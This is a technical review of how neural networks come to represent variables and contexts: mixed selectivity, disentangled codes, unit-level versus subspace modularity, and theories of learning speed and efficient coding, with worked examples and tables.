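# Mixed selectivity and disentangled representations: do neural networks learn modular structure when units are reused across contexts?

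## What mixed, disentangled and modular mean

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in successive layers. The hidden units are those between the input and the output. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The final stage is often a linear readout, a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs that counts as a "yes" when it exceeds a threshold.

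This procedure doesn't assign meanings to hidden units. In trained networks, researchers find some units that respond to a single recognisable variable, such as colour, and many that respond to several. A unit may be active for red things and also for squares, or it may respond to colour during one task and shape during another. Neuroscientists see the same variety in brain cells. Units that respond to several variables make it harder to understand a network through its parts, because each unit belongs to several parts at once. Does learning produce such units by default? When it does, can the functions still be separable, so that an experimenter could remove one and leave the rest intact?

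Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have conflated the claim that individual neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. In their view, a network may be modular even if none of its units is specialised. Explaining how this is possible requires some definitions, and researchers do not agree on them.

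### Mixed selectivity

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as having mixed selectivity when it responds consistently and its activity depends on more than one statistically independent variable. A neuron that follows only one variable has pure selectivity. Mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables' separate effects, and nonlinear otherwise. Suppose an animal receives a context signal and then a cue. A linearly mixed cell fires a little for each alone and most for both together. A nonlinearly mixed cell might fire only when both are present, which no weighted sum of the separate effects can reproduce.

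To classify a cell, researchers fit a regression that predicts its firing rate from the chosen variables. The cell has pure selectivity if one coefficient is significant and linear mixed selectivity if several are. If adding products of the variables clearly improves the prediction on held-out data, the mixing is nonlinear.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure depends on the variables in the regression. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if written praise and spoken praise are separate variables and pure if the variable is "praise received", and both descriptions are correct.

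People who study the internals of artificial networks call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several things. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) treats "polysemantic" and "mixed selective" as two fields' names for one property. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "polysemantic" for units that respond to several unrelated properties and "mixed selective" for units that respond to combinations of task variables. It also distinguishes both from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition can make units polysemantic, but so can other things, including the rotation worked through below.

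### Disentangled representations

A factor, also called a "source" or "latent variable" in some papers, is a variable that generates the data, such as the colour, shape or position of an object in a picture. A representation is the pattern of activity across a whole layer, and it is disentangled when different factors vary separately in it. Researchers disagree about what "separately" requires. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus, with some authors using "disentangled" and "factorized" as synonyms and others keeping "factorized" for codes in which each coordinate matches one real factor.

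The loose sense is geometric. A layer's response to any input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, call a representation disentangled when it encodes two variables along orthogonal directions in this space, so that the code for one stays the same whatever the value of the other. The directions need not line up with the axes. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) turns a similar idea into a test of the subspace that carries one concept. The subspace is pure if a classifier cannot predict a second concept from it, and its interference is low if erasing it leaves the second concept's representation undamaged.

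In the strict sense, each factor must have its own units. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) call a representation "modular", not "disentangled", when each neuron depends on at most one source. The usual scoring criteria in machine learning, as listed in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025), are similar: a factor should influence only its own part of the representation, that part should be as small as possible (ideally one dimension), and a classifier should be able to read the factor from it.

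### Two variables, worked through

Suppose a layer has two hidden units, and the activity of one equals a binary variable a while the activity of the other equals a binary variable b. This code is disentangled in the strict sense. Suppose also that the task is exclusive-or (XOR), which means reporting whether exactly one of the variables is 1.

A linear readout computes w₁a + w₂b and outputs yes when the result exceeds a threshold t. The output at (0, 0) must be no, so t is at least 0. The outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be yes, so w₁ and w₂ each exceed t, and their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t. That sum is the readout's value at (1, 1), so the readout outputs yes there too. The output at (1, 1) must be no, so no choice of weights and threshold gives all four correct outputs.

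A third unit can represent the conjunction ab, which is active only when both variables are on. A single ReLU unit can compute it, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three inputs. The readout a + b − 2ab then gives the required values 0, 1, 1 and 0. Tye and colleagues describe the same change geometrically. With pure units, the four inputs are the corners of a flat rectangle, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Adding the nonlinearly mixed unit turns the rectangle into a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any subset of a tetrahedron's corners from the rest.

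Rotating the two-unit code by 45 degrees gives the new units u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

| Input (a, b) | Disentangled code (a, b) | Rotated code (u, v) | Code with conjunction (a, b, ab) | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1, 0, 0 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | no |

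Both new units depend on both variables, so neither variable has its own unit. Yet (u − v)/√2 recovers a exactly, (u + v)/√2 recovers b, and the two directions are still orthogonal, so the code is still disentangled in the loose sense but not in the strict one. A linear readout can decode a and b as easily as before and still can't compute XOR. This is because linear mixing only rotates the representation here, and adding a dimension requires nonlinear mixing. The share of mixed units in a layer is therefore a poor guide to what a readout can do with it.

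Pure and linearly mixed units do differ when activity cannot fall below zero, as with ReLU units and firing neurons. The unit v then needs a bias of 0.71 to stay non-negative, which raises the pair's average summed squared activity from 1 to 1.5. Tye and colleagues note more generally that pure neurons use less energy than linearly mixed ones under this constraint.

### Modules, and the difference between factors and contexts

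"Modular" is the most loosely used of the three words. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), a preprint by Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman, compared modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks important and nobody can define. The journal version (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural modularity, where units are more densely connected within their group than outside it, from functional modularity, where groups perform distinct functions. This report is about functional modularity. In the paper's small test networks, fairly strong structural modularity produced only weak functional specialisation.

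Much of the work on modularity concerns contexts. A context is an input or situation that changes which response to the same stimulus is correct. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, give the example of a shopper whose choice of fruit depends on whether it is for a snack now or for later in the week. They describe three ways a hidden layer can handle contexts. Each context may have its own group of units, which are inactive in the other context. They call this explicit modularity; a plainer name is unit-level modularity. Or the same units may take part in both contexts, but with the activity in each context confined to its own subspace, or set of directions. This is implicit or subspace modularity, and it can be a rotated version of the explicit kind. Finally, the code may be unstructured, mixing everything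 without separate groups of units or context-specific subspaces.

Node reuse, in which the same units serve several contexts, may still follow a pattern. Ostojic and Fusi suggest plotting each neuron as a point according to how strongly it responds to each variable. Neurons with pure selectivity form clusters along the axes, while unstructured mixing produces one round cloud. Clusters elsewhere indicate structured mixed selectivity, in which there are a few identifiable groups of neurons, each with its own mixture of variables.

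Saha and colleagues define exactly how these notions nest. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix Q and split the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They then test for a double dissociation, in which deleting block A harms function A and spares B, and deleting block B does the reverse. If a layer passes when Q can only reorder the units, it has unit-level modularity. If Q can also rotate the space, passing shows what they call orthogonal modularity. Linear modularity, the weakest notion, allows Q to be any invertible matrix that does not stretch the space too unevenly. The functions can be two tasks or two properties of the same image, so the definitions cover both contexts and factors.

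That generality is useful, but it can obscure the difference between separating factors and separating contexts. Let a and b be factors as before, and let c be a context signal. The correct answer is a when c is 0 and b when c is 1.

A layer with three pure units, one each for a, b and c, separates the factors perfectly but does not separate the contexts at all, because the units for a and b behave identically in both. The layer also fails the task, because the readout has only one set of weights but needs a larger weight on a than on b in one context and the reverse in the other. Johnston and Fusi make the general point that a linear readout cannot learn context-dependent rules of this sort from a disentangled code.

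Two ReLU units solve it. ReLU(a − c) equals a when c is 0 and is silent otherwise, and ReLU(b + c − 1) equals b when c is 1 and is silent otherwise. Their sum is the right answer. This layer is modular by context in the strictest, unit-level sense. Yet each of these modular units is also nonlinearly mixed by Tye and colleagues' definition, because its response depends on both a factor and the context, and the two effects do not add.

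A layer can also separate contexts without giving each factor its own units. Suppose each context has its own pair of units, which carry the rotated mixtures u and v while that context is on, with a bias to keep them above zero. Each unit then belongs to one context but mixes both factors. A report that a network "is modular" or "has mixed selectivity" is hard to interpret until we know which variables it refers to.

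### What each kind of code is good for

The dimension of a code is the number of independent directions that the layer's responses span. A disentangled code needs one dimension for each variable. The number of possible combinations of binary variables is 2 to the power of the number of variables, which is 1,024 for ten variables and over a million for twenty. A code that lets a linear readout produce any yes-or-no function of those combinations needs about as many dimensions as there are combinations.

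The extra dimensions let a linear readout compute more functions. With two variables, a linear readout of the disentangled code can produce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions, all except XOR and its opposite. With three variables it can produce 104 of 256, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536. A linear readout of a fully mixed code can produce all of them, so learning a new task only requires finding new readout weights.

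The disentangled code instead allows generalisation to combinations left out of training. If a readout of this code learns to detect a using only inputs on which b is off, it puts its weight on the unit for a, and that weight works just as well when b is on. This fails for a code with four units, one for each combination of a and b. Training sets weights for the two units that are active when b is off, but when b is on, the other two units are active and their weights are untrained. Ostojic and Fusi therefore place disentangled codes between two extremes. Random high-dimensional activity is very flexible but generalises poorly, while a one-dimensional code that keeps only the answer to the current task generalises well but is useless for anything else.

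Mixing also makes the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma, who modelled noisy neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. The averaging made the individual stimuli harder to reconstruct, and in numerical comparisons it did more harm than halving the neurons' gain.

Few real tasks require every possible function, so the choice is less stark than exponential growth would make it. Tye and colleagues calculate that if two tasks each use their own half of twenty variables, the number of mixed neurons falls from 1,048,576 to 2,048. Johnston and Fusi find that context-modular codes grow only linearly with the number of variables and can solve contextual tasks, though not arbitrary ones. Nonlinear mixing also need not produce a high-dimensional representation. A network that has learned one task may contain only the few conjunctions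 that task requires, as the XOR network needed a single unit for ab.

How much of a trained network's mixing reflects the task depends on how it was trained. In rich learning, training reshapes the hidden units to fit the task. In lazy learning, the hidden units stay near their random starting point and training mainly adjusts the readout, so their mixing comes largely from the random start. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* illustrates the contrast with a task in which people decide whether to plant trees. Leaf density determines success in one garden and branch density in the other. Lazy networks kept the input's full grid of leafiness and branchiness, while rich networks compressed whichever property was irrelevant in the current garden. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports a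 matching contrast in deep image-processing networks, whose hidden layers were structured under rich learning and task-agnostic under lazy learning.

### Two fields and a muddled vocabulary

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that responded to single features, such as the orientation of an edge. This is called pure selectivity, and for a long time most theories of the cortex assumed it. Later work found neurons in the human temporal lobe that responded to very specific concepts, such as the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron". Stefano Fusi, a theorist at Columbia University, told the university's Zuckerman Institute in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that the field had for decades discarded neurons whose responses nobody could understand. Tye and colleagues recall that one of them was accused at a major meeting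 of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge" for suggesting that neurons do more than one thing.

The computational case for mixing was made long before neuroscientists accepted it. Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, had an intermediate layer with random connections to the input, and the mixed units in that layer allowed a linear readout to make hard classifications. Neuroscientists changed their view after recordings from the prefrontal cortex, above all those of Rigotti and colleagues in 2013, linked nonlinear mixing to high-dimensional neural activity.

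Machine learning researchers, meanwhile, aimed to learn codes with a separate dimension or subspace for each factor, an idea close to the one neuroscientists were giving up. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) traces this aim to Bengio and colleagues in 2013 and Higgins and colleagues in 2017. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that it is unattainable without labels or built-in assumptions. Dorrell and colleagues describe the arguments in both fields as one "modules vs. mixtures debate".

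Part of that debate is about terminology. In the conference poster *GAC update*, Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) trace the seemingly contradictory findings to conceptual confusion. They argue that frameworks such as mixed selectivity, modularity and disentangled coding lack consistent operational definitions, and that many lack experimentally testable criteria. Some of these frameworks describe the tuning of single neurons, while others describe the geometry of a population. Many coding properties also depend on which variables the investigator uses to describe the responses. For example, the rotated code has mixed units and is disentangled as a population, but its units count as pure if the investigator uses a + b and b − a as the variables.

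According to the poster, such contradictions can often be reconciled, but the researchers behind it still disagree on some points. A session that Meenakshi Khosla, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues organised included a debate titled "Geometry is all you need vs. Tuning matters", with Fusi and David Klindt for geometry and Kanwisher and Khosla for tuning. If only a linear readout uses the code, geometry does seem to be enough, because rotating the code doesn't change what the readout can do. But rotation does change what happens when a single unit is damaged. Deleting one unit from the code (a, b) removes one variable and keeps the other. Deleting u from the rotated code leaves only b − a, which is zero both when the two variables are off and when they are on.

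## Theory of learning speed: why shared units can win

A network can solve a contextual task with separate units for each context or with units shared across contexts, so the task alone doesn't determine which kind it will learn. In one group of theories, the outcome depends on how fast each solution grows during training. Gradient descent strengthens some solutions sooner than others, and once one has removed most of the error, little remains to drive the growth of the rest.

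### How fast an association grows

The theory starts from deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but no nonlinear function in their units, so they can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Their learning is still nonlinear, because each layer's weights change at a rate that depends on the other layers' weights.

Take the smallest case, with one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the two weights are w₁ and w₂, the network multiplies its input by a = w₁w₂. Suppose the correct multiplier is s. Gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, times w₂, and changes w₂ in proportion to the same error times w₁. If the weights start out equal they stay equal, and their product obeys

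τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a itself is tiny. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which a reaches half its final value:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

With a starting value a₀ of 0.001, an association is half learned after about 3.45τ for s = 1 and 1.90τ for s = 2. At 1.90τ, the weaker association has reached only about 4% of its final strength. This gap depends on a small starting value. With a₀ = 0.3, the two times are 0.42τ and 0.43τ, so the stronger association has no lead.

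In a larger network, s becomes a set of numbers. Researchers compute the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs, then use singular value decomposition to split it into independent associations, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strength of each association is its singular value. If the weights line up with these patterns early in training, each association grows according to the equation above, with an extra constant for the variance of the inputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reviews an example in which a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants has a larger singular value than the difference between a canary and a salmon, so the network learns it earlier.

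### Gates and pathways

A linear network can't solve XOR or any contextual task. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduces the gated deep linear network, which keeps the mathematics of linear networks but gives each layer and each connection a gate that is on or off for a given input. The parts that are on behave linearly. A pathway is a route from input to output through this network. The experimenter fixes the gates for every input in advance, and gradient descent trains only the weights.

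The gates affect learning only through the correlations. For pathway p, the correlation between inputs and targets is

Σʸˣ(p) = ⟨g(p) y xᵀ⟩

where x is the input, y is the target output, g(p) is 1 when the pathway is on and 0 when it is off, and the angle brackets mean an average over the whole training set. Inputs that switch the pathway off add nothing to the average. Each pathway is therefore a linear network with its own effective dataset, and other things being equal, the pathway with the largest singular value learns first. A companion formula, Σˣ(j, p) = ⟨g(j) x xᵀ g(p)⟩, measures how far the inputs of pathways j and p overlap, and hence how much the output of one reduces the error that remains for the other.

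Learning speed also depends on how many pathways run through a set of weights. The update to those weights is a sum over all the pathways, so a weight matrix that serves many pathways receives more training than one that serves a single pathway.

### The neural race

Saxe and colleagues used a routing task to study how sharing units affects learning speed. An item arrives through one of M input channels, and the network must report the item's properties through one of M output channels. The M² routes are contexts only in a loose sense, because the item's properties are the same on all of them.

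A network can give each route its own hidden pathway, pass all routes through one hidden layer, or share each pathway among some of the routes. Let M be the number of channels on each side and P the number of routes that share a hidden pathway. When the network trains on every route, the input and output weights learn at a rate proportional to √P/M², and the hidden weights at a rate proportional to P/M². With ten channels on each side, full sharing (P = 100) makes the input and output weights learn 10 times as fast as no sharing (P = 1), and the hidden weights 100 times as fast. A shared hidden layer learns from every input, while a dedicated pathway learns only from the one input in a hundred that uses its route.

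Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race. If a network contains both shared and dedicated pathways, the shared ones reduce the error first and end up producing most of the output. The first hidden layer then doesn't encode which channel an item arrived through. This is the most complete form of node reuse, and the gates do all the routing. This reuse also lets the network handle routes it never practised, because each new input channel leads to the same internal code, which every output channel already uses.

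The advantage depends on enough shared experience and small starting weights. In simulations with ten channels on each side, sharing became reliable once the network had trained on about 40% of the routes. The researchers found a similar threshold with rotated and scrambled versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (1,600 routes) and MNIST (10,000 routes). Networks with large starting weights still learned their trained routes perfectly, but each channel kept its own random code and the networks failed on untrained routes.

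Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, later came close to testing this mechanism directly. On the same task, they compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Spectral GD, a simplified version of the optimiser Muon. Spectral GD rescales every update so that all its directions have equal strength, which removes the differences in learning speed that the race depends on. The network had seven channels on each side and was trained on only two of the seven outputs for each input. Ordinary gradient descent found the shared code and gave correct answers on all 49 routes. Spectral GD also reached zero training error, but it memorised the 14 trained routes and failed on the others. Sharing therefore seems to come from unequal learning speeds, as the theory requires, and not merely from the network's architecture. The result also means that sharing can't be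 assumed to be the default for every network, because some recent language models, including DeepSeek-V4, use Muon. In the same paper, a small two-layer transformer failed to extrapolate to related but unseen data when trained with full Muon, but succeeded when trained with ordinary gradient descent.

### A gated twin for ReLU networks

In the routing task, the experimenters chose the gates, and an item's properties never depended on the route. Jarvis and colleagues examined what happens when a standard ReLU network has to find its own gates and when a task requires different answers in different contexts.

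Jarvis and colleagues began with the fact that a ReLU unit acts as its own gate. Its output is its total input multiplied by a step function, which is 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Copying those ones and zeros into a gated linear network of the same shape reproduces the ReLU network's outputs. They define a Rectified Linear Network, or ReLN, as a gated deep linear network whose output matches that of a particular ReLU network on every training input and at every moment of training. A ReLN always exists, but it explains nothing if it has a separate gate for each unit. It is useful when it has only a few distinct gating patterns, because each pattern then identifies a group of units that work together.

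Their first test extends XOR by adding a third coordinate to each of the four inputs. The first two coordinates are −1 or 1, and the target is 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third coordinate is Δ times the target. When Δ is 0, the task is plain XOR. When Δ is above 0, a network could separate the two classes with a flat boundary using only the third coordinate, where the classes are 2Δ apart.

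Jarvis and colleagues compared two ways of gating. In the linear design, one pathway is on for both positive examples and another for both negative ones. In the XOR design, each of the four inputs has its own pathway. A pathway's gated correlation is an average over all four examples, with zeros for those that are gated off. The positive examples are (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ). In a shared pathway, their first two coordinates cancel, which leaves a correlation of (0, 0, Δ/2) and a singular value of Δ/2. A pathway with only one example avoids the cancellation, but its average includes three zeros, so its singular value is √(1/8 + Δ²/16).

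| Δ | Linear design (two pathways) | XOR design (four pathways) | Faster design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | XOR |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | XOR |
| √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 | neither |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | linear |

A ReLU network with 128 hidden units learned whichever design was faster, switching between them at about Δ = √(2/3). For smaller positive Δ, it learned a nonlinear solution even though a linear one was available.

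This example, which concerns factors, shows that learning speed can favour either kind of unit. In the linear design the units come to depend on the third coordinate alone, while in the XOR design each unit responds to one combination of all three. When two examples share a pathway, their correlations add up where they agree and cancel where they conflict, so sharing speeds up learning only if they agree enough.

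### Three contexts and four pathways

The main experiment in *Make Haste Slowly* uses a task with eight items and three contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), a short conference paper, introduced the task as a model of how children learn which properties matter in which situation. Each of the 24 item-context pairs is a one-hot input, in which one of eight numbers is 1 to mark the item, one of three is 1 to mark the context, and the rest are 0.

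The network must produce a set of labels for the item. One block of labels, running from "Alive" to "Petals", is the same in every context and forms a hierarchy in which everything is alive, only animals can move, and only birds have feathers. Each of the three other blocks applies in only one context, and the network must output zeros for it in the other two. A linear network can't do this, because it can't switch an item's labels on and off with the context.

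Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer and found a gated twin with four pathways. One, the common pathway, is always on and learns what it can of the average over all contexts. The other three are each on in two of the three contexts, so no unit belonged to a single context. The twin closely matched the ReLU network's error throughout training, its outputs at several points in training, and the relative positions of all 24 inputs in the hidden layer. To check that the ReLU network itself had this pattern, they also recorded at intervals through several training runs which units were on for which inputs, then grouped the units with a standard clustering algorithm. Four clusters reproduced the four gating patterns.

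It isn't obvious how units that are on in two contexts can produce labels for one. Take a label that applies only in context 1, and let d be the amount by which a certain item's value on that label differs from the average over items. The output should contain d in context 1 and nothing in the other contexts. The common pathway can't change its treatment of the item with the context, so the best it can do is to supply d/3 everywhere. Given that, only one set of contributions from the other pathways produces the right totals:

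| Context | Common pathway | On in 1 and 2 | On in 1 and 3 | On in 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d/3 | d/3 | d/3 | off | d |
| 2 | d/3 | d/3 | off | −2d/3 | 0 |
| 3 | d/3 | off | d/3 | −2d/3 | 0 |

Every pathway contributes to wrong labels in some context where it is on, and the other pathways cancel the error. Jarvis and colleagues describe this as a fine balance that leads to mistakes if disturbed.

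In structured mixed selectivity, an observer can identify each group of units by the contexts in which it is on. Such a network can show a double dissociation. Deleting the pathway for contexts 1 and 3 impairs performance in context 1 but not in context 2, where that pathway is off, while deleting the pathway for contexts 2 and 3 impairs context 2 but not context 1. A researcher who tested only contexts 1 and 2 might conclude that each has its own units, even though both deletions also impair context 3.

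### Why one pathway per context is slower

A network with a common pathway and one pathway for each context could solve the task just as well. Jarvis and colleagues trained a gated network of this kind, and its error fell more slowly than the ReLU network's.

The gated correlation formula suggests why. To simplify, we assume that all four blocks of labels have the same structure across items, and we count only the item inputs. For a pathway that is on in m contexts, the shared labels add up m times and there are m blocks of context-specific labels, so the largest singular value of its gated correlation at the start of training is proportional to √(m² + m). That is 1.41 for one context, 2.45 for two and 3.46 for all three. The common pathway therefore learns first, and meanwhile a two-context pathway grows about 1.7 times as fast as a one-context pathway. The labels of different contexts are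 on different outputs, so they don't cancel as the XOR examples did.

This calculation is no longer decisive once the common pathway has finished learning. A pathway serving only context 1 then has to add two-thirds of that context's labels and remove one-third of the labels for each of the other two contexts. A pathway serving contexts 1 and 2 has to add one-third of the labels for each of those contexts and remove two-thirds of the labels for context 3. These corrections are equally large, so in the symmetrical case both kinds of pathway are equally correlated with the remaining error. The two-context pathways probably get their advantage from the head start they gain earlier.

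Jarvis and colleagues offer a proof that the four-pathway solution is the unique winner. It begins with a lemma about which inputs can turn on a single ReLU unit. With two items (weights a and b) and two contexts (weights c and d), no unit can be on for item 2 in context 1 and for item 1 in context 2 but off for the other two combinations. Being on for the first two requires b + c and a + d to be positive, which makes the sum of all four weights positive. Being off for the other two requires a + c and b + d to be zero or negative, which makes the same sum zero or negative. Jarvis and colleagues also set aside units that gate by item alone, because their output would not depend on the context. They conclude that a unit must either gate by context or be on for a single input.

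The uniqueness proposition then eliminates alternatives:

1. Removing an input feature or an output label from a pathway's dataset can never raise its largest singular value. This follows from a generalised form of the Cauchy interlacing theorem, a standard result on matrices.
2. The common pathway's inputs and outputs contain no negative numbers, so removing an example from it can't make it faster either. An always-on pathway with every feature is therefore the fastest one possible.
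3. After the common pathway has finished, the context inputs have no correlation with the remaining error. A pathway for a single input could then learn only from the item feature, which by the same theorem is slower.
4. Only pathways for one context and pathways for two contexts remain.

The last comparison was simulated, not derived. The two-context pathways learned faster and matched the ReLU network. When the researchers trained all six possible context pathways together with the common one, the one-context pathways stayed inactive.

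The lemma has a gap, however, because its proof excludes only the diagonal pattern. A unit with weights of −1 and 2 for the items and 0 and 2 for the contexts is off for item 1 in context 1 and on for the other three combinations, which is neither gating by context nor a response to a single input. Eight items and three contexts allow many more such patterns, and the proposition does not compare how fast they learn. This doesn't refute the result, since the clustering found no sign of such units. But the case for the four pathways depends more on how well the twin matches the trained network than on the proof of uniqueness.

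### More contexts and another layer

Jarvis and colleagues repeated the analysis with four and five contexts and gave every block of labels the same hierarchical structure. This symmetry let them derive exact formulas for the whole course of learning, which agreed with the simulations. As before, with C contexts there was one common pathway and C context pathways, each on in all contexts but one, so a typical context unit serves two of three contexts, three of four, or four of five.

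They read this as a growing bias towards node reuse, and it is one if reuse is measured by the number of contexts in which each unit is active. But exactly one group of units is silent in each context, so an observer can still tell the contexts apart from single units by seeing which are silent.

Adding a second hidden layer removes the restriction in the lemma, because the later layer can gate on combinations of item and context, but the network made little use of this. All units in the first hidden layer were on for every input, so that layer was fully shared and acted as a linear one. The second hidden layer again had a common pathway and pathways for two of the three contexts. The theory fitted less exactly here. Over 100 runs, the error of both the ReLU network and its gated counterpart fell at varying times, because the weights aligned with the patterns in the data sooner in some runs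 than in others. The common pathway typically aligned around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the context pathways appeared only around epoch 12,000. Some runs never found the best features. In their conference slides, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) call the dynamics of the deeper networks "inconsistent", but note that a gated network can still reproduce the distribution of those dynamics.

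### How far the result reaches

*Make Haste Slowly* gives a counterexample to the idea that a network with spare units will learn a separate group for each context. Its three-context network had 700 hidden units for 24 inputs, enough for separate groups, but rich learning still produced mixed units.

This counterexample comes from a simplified setting. One-hot items don't resemble each other, so all the structure is in the labels, and the network receives the context as an explicit signal. Neither condition holds for pictures or text. Training was also simplified, with tiny starting weights (on a scale of 10⁻⁷), the complete dataset in every update, and no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or high activity. The equations also assume that the weights align with the patterns in the data and that the correlation matrices share the same input patterns. Jarvis and colleagues can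 relax the second assumption, though this makes the equations harder to read, but the first already holds less well in the experiment with two hidden layers.

The most serious limit, which they raise themselves, is that a gated twin exists for any ReLU network but is only informative if it has few pathways. If a large network's units have thousands of different gating patterns, the twin is as hard to interpret as the network. Whether trained networks of realistic size have few patterns is an empirical question that this theory doesn't settle. Not all small contextual tasks lead to shared units either, since Johnston and Fusi found units specific to one context in their tasks.

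Later work has extended the theory of learning speed without repeating the three-context experiment. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) argue that training error often falls in steps because training passes near a series of saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the error could still fall. At each saddle point, the network behaves like one with fewer units, and leaving it adds one or a few effective units. In their simulations, the ReLU units formed groups with proportional weights, one group during the plateau and two by the end. Units with proportional weights switch on for the same inputs, so these groups are pathways in the sense used here.

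Zhang and colleagues also find that what competes in the race depends on the type of network. In linear networks, directions compete and the data determine their order, with the strongest association growing first, across all the units at once. In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's incoming weights, which include a simplified form of the attention layers in language models, units compete and their starting weights determine the order. They illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², under which larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the smaller is still below 0.01 when the larger reaches 1. If growth were proportional to size, the smaller would have reached 0.9. Quadratic networks therefore concentrate each new association in one unit, while linear networks spread it over many. The detailed analysis covers only two-layer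 networks of these two types, and its extension to deep networks is a conjecture.

For factors, the closest counterpart is Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*. They consider objects with a shape and a colour, and measure the direction in the hidden layer that separates squares from circles, once among red objects and once among blue ones. The cosine of the angle between these directions is 1 if the code for shape is the same whatever the colour, which is the loose sense of disentangled. For a linear network with two layers, they prove that training ends at

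α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

Here νₓ is the strength of the shape-colour interaction in the inputs divided by the strength of shape, and νᵧ is the same ratio for the targets. If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6. If the targets report only shape and colour, νᵧ is 0 and α is 1. In ReLU networks the outcome depended less on the targets and more on the inputs. The formula describes directions, so it does not limit how many factors a single unit responds to. Gradient descent can align factors with separate directions in a network that uses the same units in every context.

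None of these follow-ups is fully independent. Saxe is an author of two of them, and Zhang is an author of both the Muon study and the saddle-point study.

The absence of regularisation may matter most in practice. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) offers relevant evidence from sparse multitask training of a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 300 units each. The network had to apply five arithmetic rules to the same pair of numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Weights in the earlier layers tended to support several rules, while the deeper layers contained more weights that supported just one. When the researchers kept only the weights for a selected set of rules, the network still performed those rules but did less well on the others. These tasks differ too much from the three-context task for a direct comparison. Still, the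 shared early layer resembles the one that Jarvis and colleagues found, and the rule-specific weights in deeper layers suggest that a pressure towards sparsity can outweigh the speed advantage of sharing.

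## Theory of efficient codes: when one unit per variable is cheapest

The three-context network was trained without a penalty on large weights, but most practical training includes one, and a brain spends energy on every spike. A second group of theories starts from these facts. They leave out the neural race and compare finished codes to find which carries the required information with the smallest weights or the least energy. Neuroscientists call this idea the efficient coding hypothesis and usually trace it to Horace Barlow's 1961 work. Most of its results concern factors, and contexts play only a minor part.

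### Independent variables

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, began with two facts about real neurons: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. Their first theorem considers a layer whose activity z is a weighted sum of factors e plus a bias b:

z = Me + b

The factors are independent, have a mean of zero and range from −a to a. The energy of the code is the average of the summed squared activity of the units. Whittington and colleagues hold the total variance of the units constant, because otherwise a code with no activity would use the least energy. Under these conditions, each unit represents at most one factor in every non-negative code with minimal energy.

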